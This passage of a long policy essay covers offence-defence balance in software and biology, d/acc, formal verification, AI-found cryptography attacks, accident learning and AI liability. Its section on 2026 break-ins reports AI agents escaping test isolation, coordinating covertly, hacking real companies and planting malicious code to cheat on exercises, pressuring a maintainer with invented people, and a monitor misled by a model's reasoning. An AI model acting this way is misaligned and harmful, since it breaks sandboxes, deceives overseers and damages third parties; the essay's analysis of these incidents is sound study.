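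| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws only the attacker holds, on average | Chance that the attacker holds at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 25 | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 10% |

When both sides search a little, they mostly find different flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more zero days. Once each side has found more than half of the flaws, the defenders have found most of what the attacker finds. But the last column shows that if the attacker needs only one flaw, the defenders gain almost nothing until they have found nearly all of them.

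The model leaves out, among other things, that programmers keep adding new flaws, so defenders have to find them faster than they appear. It also leaves out that attackers and defenders may use similar tools and find the same flaws, which helps the defenders. If their discoveries overlapped completely, the attacker would have no zero days, however hard they searched. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore call the short-term effect of automated searching ambiguous, but they expect very good tools to favour defence.

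They also describe four conditions that together produce this pattern. First, any point that is fully defended must hold. Second, with enough spending, defenders must be able to defend every point fully. Third, at some lower level of spending, attackers must be able to find gaps. Fourth, the attack must fail if it fails at every point, but have some success if it gets through at any point.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor works 80 per cent of the time. Ten missiles produce two hits on average, and a hundred produce twenty. The ship can't solve this by firing many more interceptors, because they would get in one another's way. The attacker therefore keeps benefiting as both sides spend more.

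### Why pathogens may not follow the curve

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens to future work, and the later, safer part of the curve may not exist for them. A program has a limited number of flaws at any one time, but a virus can be changed in an enormous number of ways. A genome of 30,000 letters, about the length of the Covid virus's, has 90,000 variants that differ by a single letter and about four billion that differ by two. Nearly all of these would be no more dangerous than the original, but nobody could test them all to find the exceptions.

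Finding a dangerous variant of a virus shows that it is possible but doesn't get rid of it. A programmer who finds a software flaw, by contrast, can usually remove it, which makes an attacker's knowledge of it useless on every computer that has the update. Cunningham argues more generally that better searching helps defenders if they can fix the vulnerabilities they find, but helps attackers if defenders can only monitor them, because people can't monitor an ever-growing number of vulnerabilities.

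Vaccines come closest to fixing the vulnerability, but each one has to be given to people. The neuroscientist Chris Said, replying to Tabarrok, imagines attackers making hundreds of new viruses. Even if scientists could make hundreds of vaccines, few people would want to take them all, and biology limits how well one vaccine can protect against many viruses.

Some defences avoid this problem because they work without anyone knowing which virus is coming. Air filters, for example, remove many different viruses from a room. Suppose each infected person would normally infect 2.5 others. If cleaner air cuts transmission by 40 per cent, the number falls to 1.5. If tests and masks cut what remains by another 40 per cent, it falls to 0.9, and the outbreak shrinks. Either measure alone would leave the outbreak growing. Such defences resemble the defended border more than the search for software flaws,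 because they protect the whole line at once. They would still fail against a virus that did not spread through the air, or one so contagious that a 64 per cent reduction wasn't enough.

### Choosing what to build first

People can build such defences before an attack happens. In 2002 Bostrom proposed differential technological development, whose aim is to build them before the dangerous technologies arrive.

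Suppose a technique that lets amateurs make dangerous viruses is ten years away, and a reliable system for detecting new diseases is fourteen years away. The world would be exposed for four years. Doubling the speed of all research would reduce this to two years. Bringing only the detection system forward by four years would remove the gap.

Choosing which technologies to speed up is hard. A tool for finding software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, and von Neumann thought people could never separate the useful techniques from the harmful ones. But differential development can work without a perfect separation if funders are right somewhat more often than they are wrong. Some choices are also easier, since an air filter is much harder to misuse than a method for making viruses more contagious.

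Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave the idea a political form in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He called it "d/acc", where "acc" means acceleration and "d" can mean defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He wants decentralisation because too many plans to save the world give a small group great power and hope that it will behave well. He argues that people need a strong protector when attack is easy, and that the protector may never give up power, while weaker governments can survive when defence is easy. His example is Switzerland, whose mountains helped it to remain independent while it left most decisions to local government and referendums.

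Buterin doesn't expect markets to build the right things on their own. He notes that air pollution fell in many rich countries over the twentieth century and that solar panels became far better, and he attributes both to deliberate work by engineers, companies and governments. This account is fair, but in both cases people also had decades to respond. Londoners could see the smog of 1952, and most of them survived it and could demand cleaner air.

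Lack of time is also the objection Buterin found most convincing. In his revised account, *d/acc* (2025), he considers what to do if very powerful AI is only about five years away, too soon to finish building the defences. He first suggests making people legally liable for harm. If that weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two.

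Buterin describes one way to do this, in which each piece of industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that stopped it working unless three international bodies all signed an approval every week. The approval would cover every machine or none, so a government couldn't quietly exempt its army. This matters to Buterin because he thinks militaries are the most likely source of a disaster with superintelligent AI, and safety laws usually exempt them.

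This scheme is far from defence without central command, because three organisations would be able to switch off most of the world's AI. Buterin limits it to industrial hardware and regards it as a stopgap, because in five years a laptop may be able to do what only a supercomputer can do now. The pause would help only if people used the time to build defences.

Later that year, Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, argued against a scenario in which AI kills everyone. He objected that the scenario gives enormous new powers to only one side, and asked what would happen if people's defences improved as much. He conceded that many of his countermeasures would be unrealistic to deploy soon. Another difficulty is that people in such a scenario would rely on AI systems to design their defences, and if the best systems were all working together against them, those systems could do the job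 badly on purpose.

### Where the money came from

Much of the early money for d/acc came from Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency whose creators sent Buterin a huge number of coins in 2021 as a marketing tactic. Part of this money funded two organisations, CryptoRelief and Balvi. CryptoRelief first responded to the Covid crisis and later supported medical research in India. According to *My techno-optimism*, Balvi has funded work on vaccines, air filters, cheap tests, germ-killing ultraviolet light and software that looks for early signs of epidemics in public data. It requires the projects to be open source, so that anyone can use and check the results.

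The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risk, also received coins, worth about $500 million according to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's AI Strategy* (2026). Buterin has since questioned the institute's turn towards political campaigning. He worries that politically enforced biosafety restrictions could eventually lead to a ban on open-source AI. People can therefore agree that the world needs better defences, and even fund the same organisation, but disagree about what governments should do.

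The danger of pandemics influenced how Buterin spent the coins, but it wasn't why he had them. If the coins' creators had chosen another marketing tactic, Covid would have been just as dangerous and Balvi might not exist. Balvi is therefore evidence that private donors can fund defences, but poor evidence that danger reliably attracts the money for them.

The economist Eli Dourado (2024) is more hopeful, arguing in *The political economy of d/acc* that private groups have provided many public goods throughout economic history, and that people could use similar methods to reduce the risks of AI. The methods tried so far have had mixed results. One is quadratic funding, which adds matching money to donations in a way that favours projects with many supporters. Buterin, who helped develop it, acknowledges the criticism that it becomes a popularity contest, in which projects that people see every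 day get money while obscure software that many other programs depend on gets none. This is a serious weakness in a system for funding security, because attackers can exploit flaws in little-known programs.

Gitcoin, an organisation that runs such funding rounds, says d/acc still has "significant funding gaps", including in open-source security. Some defensive products can also attract ordinary investors. Alongside its interview with Buterin, the 80,000 Hours podcast promoted "def/acc at EF", a programme for founders of defensive technology companies. Companies have a reason to sell products such as air testers, which customers can buy to protect themselves, but less reason to supply protection that nobody can charge for.

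### Finding flaws and proving there are none

In 2019 Garfinkel and Dafoe wrote that people consistently found software flaws that automated tools missed. By 2026 the AI company Anthropic had shown that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in a very wide range of software without human help. Attackers can use the same ability, and AI models have already broken into real companies' systems during tests.

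Whether this helps attackers or defenders more depends partly on how quickly people install fixes. Suppose each side finds 99 of 100 flaws, but a computer has only 80 per cent of the available fixes. The attacker then has about 21 ways in, instead of the one that would remain if every fix were installed. Cunningham quotes the security executive Heather Adkins, who said in 2024 that people were finding more flaws, probably because of AI, but that it was unclear whether this had changed the balance. She expected the outcome to depend on which side finds flaws faster and how quickly defenders fix them.

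Formal verification could let defenders avoid much of this race. A programmer writes down exactly what a program must never do, then proves mathematically that it can't do it. A computer checks every step of the proof. Unlike testing, which covers only the inputs somebody tried, a proof covers every input within its scope, including ones nobody has thought of.

Formal verification is decades old but has been too expensive for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) forecast that AI would lower the cost and bring the method into mainstream programming.

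AI systems are getting better at the mathematics involved. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* points out that they have helped solve several long-standing problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed. They have also translated modern prize-winning proofs into Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and filled in gaps along the way.

This suggests that AI could make formal verification, an old defence, cheaper, though success with theorems doesn't show how much cheaper proofs about ordinary software will become. Galois goes further and suggests that security may no longer depend on racing to patch the next flaw, but it works on formal verification and so has an interest in this being true. A proof covers only the properties the programmer specified, so a program proven not to crash might still reveal private data. A proof also can't stop an employee from giving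 a password to a convincing stranger, and Cunningham guesses that AI will help attackers more than defenders with that kind of deception.

Verified code protects people only once they use it. In *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, astrangeattractor recommends starting with widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, with definite plans for getting people to adopt the verified versions. Larger systems need other protections in the meantime. Defenders can copy a verified program to millions of computers at almost no cost, an advantage they lack in biology.

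### The cryptography discoveries of 2026

Encryption depends on mathematical problems too hard for an attacker to solve. In 2026, AI systems began to find better ways to solve some of them, which tested how quickly defenders could respond.

The first test was HAWK, a digital signature scheme entered in a competition run by NIST, the US government's standards agency. Experts had been free to attack it since 2022, and it had passed two rounds of review. In July 2026 Anthropic announced a much better attack. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview developed and checked it in about 60 hours. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected work from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions were still impractical to break.

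HAWK's designers withdrew it 17 hours after the announcement, according to the newsletter qtonicquantum. Anthropic had told them about the attack in June, so they had more than those 17 hours to assess it. Nobody had to replace HAWK in working systems because it was still only a candidate.

The next results concerned ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards that NIST published in 2024 to replace older methods that a large quantum computer could break. Both rely on problems about structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. An internal Anthropic model found a quantum algorithm that solves some of these problems faster than any known method, but only when the problems are extremely large.

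For example, suppose the work for an old attack doubles with each unit added to the key, while the work for a new attack grows by only half with each unit but starts out a million times greater. The new attack is slower for keys shorter than 48 units and faster for longer ones. Anthropic's attack follows the same pattern, but it becomes faster only for keys far longer than any that people use.

Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption* reports that Anthropic showed its findings to several cryptographers on 16 November and published them on 30 November. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 outside experts, published its assessment the same day. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, the panel found that the attack fell far short of breaking either standard. The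 panel advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards because the older methods are much easier for a quantum computer to break.

The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the panel expected researchers to improve the attack soon. The panel asked NIST to approve a wider variety of methods, even less efficient ones, and encouraged organisations to combine methods based on different mathematics. An attacker would then have to solve two unrelated problems instead of one.

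NIST responded on 3 December. It reaffirmed its confidence in the new standards and said it would publish a faster timetable for retiring the old ones, but it gave no dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*.

This response was quick and sensible, and no single authority directed it. But much of it depended on earlier work by a government agency, which had organised the search for replacements before anyone could build the quantum computers they were meant to resist. The defenders were also lucky that Anthropic found the attack and wanted to publish it, and that nobody yet has the hardware to use it. A hostile government that found a practical attack would have kept it secret.

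The discoveries that were not made public are more worrying. On 2 December, US security agencies said that AI companies had privately told them about other discoveries, which affect some of the cryptography already in use. The agencies saw no immediate, widespread threat but urged a faster move to the new standards. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thezvi attributes these discoveries to both OpenAI and Anthropic. If two companies have made such advances, other companies or governments may soon make them too, so secrecy can probably protect the old methods only for a while.

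Secrecy also makes it harder for defenders to act. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complains that NIST named no affected algorithms and that, as he understands it, the experts who know the details have promised not to discuss them. A company deciding which systems to replace first therefore has to work from hints. Publishing the details would help that company, but also anyone who wanted to attack systems that hadn't yet been updated.

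Those updates will take years, partly because many devices and programs come with their own cryptography and have to be updated separately. MeriTalk reports that US agencies have until the end of 2030 to adopt the new methods of agreeing on secret keys in their most important systems, and until 2035 for the rest. Even after the change, an attacker who had already copied encrypted messages could read them once breaking the old encryption became practical. Biometric Update points out that this is especially serious for records of faces and fingerprints, which people can't replace as they would a stolen password.

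## Learning from accidents and small disasters

Cryptographers were lucky to learn about the new attacks before anyone had used them. More often, people discover a danger because it has hurt somebody. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that learning from errors usually makes people safer than trying to prevent them all.

### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

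Wildavsky called the two strategies anticipation and resilience. Anticipation means predicting a danger and preventing it, which often requires a central regulator to slow down or forbid new activities. Resilience means coping with dangers once they appear and learning from them. He expected resilience to come from many people trying different things and correcting their mistakes quickly, and he thought capitalism was the best system for this.

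Wildavsky had made much of this argument nine years earlier. The reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on 28 March 1979. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter dated four days later, he denied that the accident discredited risk-taking (Wildavsky, 1979). He objected to the rule that nobody may try anything new without a guarantee against errors, and thought such a rule would have stopped the steam engine. He argued that people can imagine far more dangers than ever occur, so a society that guards against all of them will have few resources left for a danger it did not foresee.

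In the book, he adds that safety and harm often come from the same thing. A regulator who delays a new drug, for example, protects patients from its side effects but withholds the cure. He also proposes a "rule of sacrifice", which says that a system can adapt to new dangers only if its parts are free to take risks and fail. He therefore criticises governments that rescue large companies.

Wildavsky did leave some room for prevention. The sociologist James Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, reports that Wildavsky preferred anticipation when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it, and resilience when either condition fails. This test doesn't account for how large the error might be. Nobody can reliably predict an engineered pandemic, so following the test seems to mean waiting for one. Wildavsky was more careful in his letter, where he recommended guarding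 against the most likely or most dangerous evils. He said he would want to limit nuclear power if it looked likely to dominate the energy industry.

Wildavsky argued that society keeps getting safer while new hazards keep arriving, so the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short also questions this evidence, replying that many of these hazards are old ones that scientists have only recently discovered. Governments organised much of the health monitoring that helped make society safer, so some of the improvement may be due to anticipation.

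### How air travel became safer

An accident makes people safer only if someone notices the error, enough people survive to respond, investigators find the cause, and people then change what they do. If each of these steps succeeds 80 per cent of the time, people learn from a single accident only 41 per cent of the time. But if the same kind of accident happens ten times, and each one gives them a fresh chance to learn, the probability that they never do is about half of 1 per cent. Learning therefore works best when accidents are frequent and small.

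Commercial aviation comes close to this ideal. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torres calculated in 2024 that between 1968 and 1977, passengers worldwide had about a 1 in 350,000 chance of dying in an air disaster each time they boarded a flight. Between 2018 and 2022, the chance was about 1 in 13.7 million, nearly 40 times lower.

Public bodies did much of the investigating. In early 1954, two British Comet jets broke up in the air within three months. Engineers at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory, put a Comet in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure in its cabin until the metal failed. They concluded that metal fatigue had caused the crashes. A public inquiry then made the findings available to rival manufacturers, who could use them to design their own jets.

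Spreading the lessons also took government action. In 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood their landing clearance and nearly hit a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines. About six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and flew into the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then created a confidential system for reporting mistakes. NASA runs the system, and it gives pilots some protection from punishment.

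A separate American agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes but cannot make rules. The law keeps its conclusions about the cause of a crash out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate. Manufacturers and airlines did most of the engineering, and they had good commercial reasons to prevent crashes. We can't tell from the death rate alone how much each group contributed, but the TWA crash suggests that companies acting alone would have shared their lessons more slowly.

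Regulators can be slow too. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the FAA estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and a second one crashed less than five months after the first, bringing the total deaths to 346.

### Where the learning stops

Nobody can learn from an accident that kills everyone, such as one Bostrom imagined, in which a physics experiment has a hidden danger. People also learn slowly from survivable errors when each attempt is expensive. The New Atlantis' *Is Nuclear Returning Too Fast or Too Slow?* argues that companies building large reactors get very few chances to learn, and may all settle on the first design that seems to work. Wind turbine makers started with small machines and scaled up gradually, so their mistakes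 were cheaper.

Some harm appears too late for people to learn from it before many more are exposed. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, usually develops decades after exposure. Britain's asbestos use peaked in the 1960s and 1970s, and the country completed its ban in 1999, but in the 2010s the disease was still killing about 2,500 people there a year.

At Three Mile Island, the warning came in time but didn't reach the operators. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake 18 months earlier, but their reactor was running at low power and wasn't seriously damaged. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged the company to give operators clearer instructions, but it hadn't done so by the time of the Three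 Mile Island accident.

The sociologist Charles Perrow drew a more pessimistic conclusion from Three Mile Island. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems have parts that interact in ways the designers didn't foresee, and they are "tightly coupled", meaning a failure spreads before anyone can work out what is happening. At Three Mile Island, for example, a light on the control panel showed whether the valve had received the signal to close, not whether it had closed. Adding safety devices may not help, because they create new interactions. Investigators can fix the combination of failures that caused one accident, but the next accident may involve a different combination.

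Perrow's argument is a problem for Wildavsky, who relied on backup systems and competing suppliers to divide the risk. As Short points out, this works only if one part's failure doesn't cause the others to fail. But Perrow didn't show how often such accidents would happen or how many people they would kill. He wanted to abandon nuclear power, which has killed far fewer people per unit of electricity than coal, even including Chernobyl.

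### Whether small disasters come first

These problems matter more because a large catastrophe can come before any smaller one of the same kind. Shovelain and Turchin cite an estimate that smaller catastrophes are two or three times as likely as larger ones. If the two sizes occur independently at those relative rates, the larger one comes first 25 to 33 per cent of the time.

For a small disaster to reduce the harm from later ones, it also has to make people prepare. In 2015 an outbreak of MERS killed 38 people in South Korea, and the government changed the law so that officials could approve new tests quickly in an emergency. It approved a Covid test in early February 2020, about two weeks after the country's first case. The SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003 killed about 800 people worldwide, but much of the funding for SARS vaccines ended once the disease had disappeared.

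Covid-19 was a small disaster by the standards of this subject. The World Health Organization estimated that it caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, roughly one-eightieth of the number needed to reach Bostrom's threshold. The pandemic led to some better defences. Drug companies showed they could produce mRNA vaccines within a year, and many cities began monitoring wastewater for viruses.

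Governments spent much less on preparing for the next pandemic than the cost of Covid would seem to justify. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that Covid would cost the United States $16 trillion. In 2021 the White House proposed a preparedness plan costing about $65 billion, less than half of 1 per cent of that estimate, and Congress funded only a small part of it. The WHO and the World Bank estimated in 2022 that preparedness needed another $10.5 billion a year in international funding. Donors had pledged about $2 billion in total to a new Pandemic Fund by 2023.

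Some of the progress has since been reversed. In August 2025 the US health department began cancelling 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, and in January 2026 the United States left the WHO. The other members adopted a pandemic treaty in May 2025 but left the rules for sharing pathogen samples, and the vaccines developed from them, for later negotiations.

Investigators also haven't agreed on whether the virus came from an animal market or a laboratory, partly because China has not provided data that the WHO's experts requested. They therefore still dispute how dangerous laboratory accidents are, which is one of the most important lessons for preventing an engineered pandemic. Covid is strong evidence that millions of deaths don't guarantee lasting preparation, though South Korea's experience shows that a government can learn from a few dozen deaths.

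### Resilience to AI

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for resilience to the dangers of AI. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations need time to adapt and are cautious where mistakes are dangerous. The slow pace would give people time to find and correct errors.

They also doubt that anyone can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe well enough to base policy on it, so they prefer measures that would help in many different futures. Some of these, such as protecting whistleblowers, need governments to act. They oppose limiting powerful AI to a few companies, because a failure at one company could then affect everyone and fewer people would be able to build defences. They would rather put protection close to the potential victims. For example, a request to an AI model for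 a marketing email doesn't reveal whether the user plans to commit fraud, but an email provider can check where a message came from and what it links to.

Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that many professionals had adopted chatbots within a few years, without waiting for their institutions to adapt. They also argued that people should prepare for dangers that are still speculative. Narayanan and Kapoor later agreed, in an essay written with these critics, that AI would not be a normal technology if developers built and deployed very strong general AI in the near future. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether developers will build and deploy such AI that soon.

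Slow adoption protects people only from AI systems that must be adopted before they can do harm. The first serious break-ins of 2026 happened during companies' own tests, and an AI model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the best-known break-in.

### The break-ins of 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI gave AI agents (models that can take actions on a computer) 898 hacking exercises. Each agent had to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, without internet access, but they could all reach a software package server that could connect to the internet.

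On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note on the server asking other agents for a missing file. Agents soon began using the server as a message board, and by 26 May one had found a way to reach the internet through it. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who responded when the server crashed in July didn't understand its significance. Staff rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests.

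The agents had a new message board by 8 July. They then used leaked passwords and previously unknown software flaws to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in search of answers to the exercises. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security staff received an alert on 19 July and linked it to the intrusion the next day.

Much of this fits Perrow's account of accidents. OpenAI designed the test runs to be independent, but a shared server let agents combine their discoveries. The difficulty of the exercises also encouraged cheating, since 93 per cent of those discussed on the message board came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Most of the agents already had the right answers when they attacked Hugging Face. They had concluded from the published rules that they also needed to show they had used the intended method, but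 OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this.

BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that a safety measure then hindered the defence. Hugging Face asked Anthropic's models for help, but their restrictions did not distinguish between analysing an attack and launching one, so Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model instead. This supports Wildavsky's point that a rule can prevent one harm while making another harder to deal with.

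OpenAI's disclosure helped a rival learn. Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three break-ins. BTPM reports that the earliest of these was in April and that neither Anthropic nor the affected companies had noticed. Anthropic later found a fourth, from January, which its first search had missed. An outside company had set up the tests and accidentally left them connected to the internet. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic then scanned 481 million records and found nothing else as severe.

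Other developers had similar accidents. A Meta model exploited a flaw in an outside service after a mistake in the test's setup, according to IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem*. *Google Gemini accessed protected systems of 3 real companies* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that Gemini guessed passwords to enter one of the companies' systems. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 tried and failed to insert malicious code into a real software project, and invented people to press its maintainer to accept the code. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) reports that the model launched the attack again in 83 per cent of reruns from one point in the test, compared with at most 13 per cent for three other models.

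### What companies and governments changed

Besides pausing some of its training, OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. Staff are expected to stop the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI says its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in, though it had improved them using what it learned from the incident.

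Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new system that blocks attempts to escape a test before they take effect. Anthropic also asked outside testers to check for internet access and confirm that every exercise has a solution. To investigate the causes, its researchers reproduced a failure where it could do no damage, as with the Comet in its tank. They deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that rewarded cheating. In simulations, it broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while the same model without this training behaved much better.

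Anthropic first blamed the real break-ins mainly on the faulty setup, but in September it concluded that its models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It couldn't find a single cause for this behaviour in Mythos 5's training. In a simulation of one incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time, which is better but still far too high. When Anthropic tested one kind of monitor on the records of the Mythos 5 break-in, the monitor missed the break-in because it accepted the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated.

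METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated the OpenAI incident with Redwood Research, and Anthropic agreed to let it investigate the Claude incidents. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that METR's researchers received the same access as employees. This outside scrutiny is useful, but it depends on the company's consent, whereas airlines can't negotiate the terms of a crash investigation. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks, and both sides must agree to extend it.

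Governments responded quickly but did little that was binding. Within two days of OpenAI's disclosure, members of the US House of Representatives had proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In early August the White House completed a voluntary scheme for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). On 29 September six companies signed an accord with President Trump that calls for internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

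At a Senate hearing the next day, METR's president, Chris Painter, urged companies and the government to tell the public more about such incidents (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* reports that OpenAI itself had asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including rules on reporting incidents. The way people found the break-ins shows why these rules are needed. Gregory Allen, a former Defense Department official, told Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, that Anthropic had found its cases because it started looking, and that nobody knew how widespread such hacking was.

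White's *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* reports that at a House subcommittee hearing on 2 December, Representative Eric Burlison wanted to know where existing laws fell short before Congress wrote new ones. Other speakers called for mandatory incident reporting and independent testing.

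## Liability, insurance and the market's supply of safety

AI companies are already subject to tort law, which lets people sue whoever harms them and doesn't require Congress to pass a new statute. If courts make a company pay for the harm it causes, the danger it creates for strangers becomes a cost to the company, and no official has to tell it which precautions to take.

Suppose a factory has a 1 per cent chance each year of an explosion that would do $10 million of damage to its neighbours. The expected damage is $100,000 a year. If the owner would have to pay for the damage, a $20,000 valve that halves the chance of an explosion is worth buying, because it cuts the owner's expected loss by $50,000 a year. If the neighbours would bear the loss, the owner has much less reason to buy the valve.

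When a boiler is insured, both the owner and the insurer stand to lose money if it explodes. The insurer can charge less to owners who have installed a safety valve, and can send someone to check. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began doing this in 1866, when boilers often exploded in American factories and steamboats. This arrangement is close to self-balancing, since greater danger raises the premium, which gives the owner a reason to reduce the danger. The government's role is mostly to run courts that can make those liable pay damages.

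### Which kinds of safety customers pay for

Companies have a reason to make products safer even when nobody sues, because customers avoid products that hurt them. Nielsen thinks this works well when the danger is immediate and the buyer can see it. His example is the Comet airliner, whose sales never recovered from its crashes, while rival manufacturers learned to build safer jets. The market explains only part of that improvement, since a government laboratory found out why the Comets had broken up.

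Markets do much worse when the harm is slow, hard to measure or spread over many people. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to chemicals called CFCs. These made kitchens safer but damaged the ozone layer, which scientists took decades to understand. Even then, a buyer gained almost nothing by choosing a refrigerator that spared the ozone layer, and only a treaty ended the use of CFCs. Commercial interest helped, because DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, had started looking for substitutes more than a decade earlier and expected to sell them.

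Nielsen expects AI companies to supply safety measures that make their products more attractive, such as training a model to behave well with customers, but to neglect or oppose those that slow their growth. OpenAI's decision to pause some training after the break-ins of 2026 is a partial exception, although those break-ins had identifiable victims and wide publicity.

Economists' usual remedy for harm to third parties is a tax equal to the damage, but the damage is hard to estimate. Nielsen notes that the US government valued the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide at roughly $50 under President Obama, less than $10 under President Trump and more than $200 under President Biden. A tax on dangerous AI would be even harder to set, because officials can at least measure how much carbon dioxide a power station emits. Liability avoids some of this difficulty, since a court can assess the harm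 after it happens.

### The judgment-proof problem

Waiting until after the harm to impose liability doesn't help if the injurer can't pay. Lawyers call such a person "judgment-proof". Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) shows how this weakens the incentive to be careful. Someone with only $30,000 has no more reason to fear a $100,000 judgment than a $30,000 one.

Suppose a company's technology has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of doing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But if the company is worth $10 billion, that is all it can lose, so its own expected loss is only $10 million a year. A precaution that costs $50 million a year and halves the chance would reduce the expected harm to society by $500 million a year but the company's expected loss by only $5 million, so a company that cares only about profit won't buy it.

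The precaution would pay for itself only if the company were worth at least $100 billion. Some AI companies are worth more. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025, and a company of that size would gain $250 million from halving the chance, so it would still turn down a precaution costing $300 million. If the possible harm were $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output, halving the chance would be worth a hundred times as much to society, but the company's gain would not increase.

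The legal rule matters too. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If courts would treat the $50 million precaution as reasonable care, a company that buys it owes nothing even if the disaster happens, while one that skips it risks everything it owns. This lowers the company value at which the precaution is worth buying from $100 billion to $50 billion. Shavell therefore found the problem less severe under negligence. However, a court can apply the negligence rule only if it knows what reasonable care would have been, which is hard to determine for AI models that nobody knows how to make reliably safe.

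### Making companies buy insurance

If the law required the company to insure itself for the full $1 trillion, a fair premium would be $1 billion a year, or $500 million with the precaution, so the company would take the precaution to get the lower premium. It wouldn't buy that much insurance voluntarily, because part of the premium would cover losses beyond what it could be made to pay. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who bought $100,000 of cover would spend seven-tenths of the premium on such losses.

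Compulsory insurance can backfire if the insurer can't tell how careful a company is. The premium then stays the same whatever the company does, and the company no longer risks its own assets. Shavell imagines an electricity company worth $200 million that has to insure a nuclear plant for $1 billion. If the insurer can't judge how well the company trains its operators, the company has less reason to train them than it had without insurance. Operators' understanding of the reactor mattered a great deal at Three Mile Island.

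A $1 trillion policy is also more than anyone could sell. Reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had $700 billion to $800 billion of capital in 2025, and they also needed it to cover hurricanes and earthquakes.

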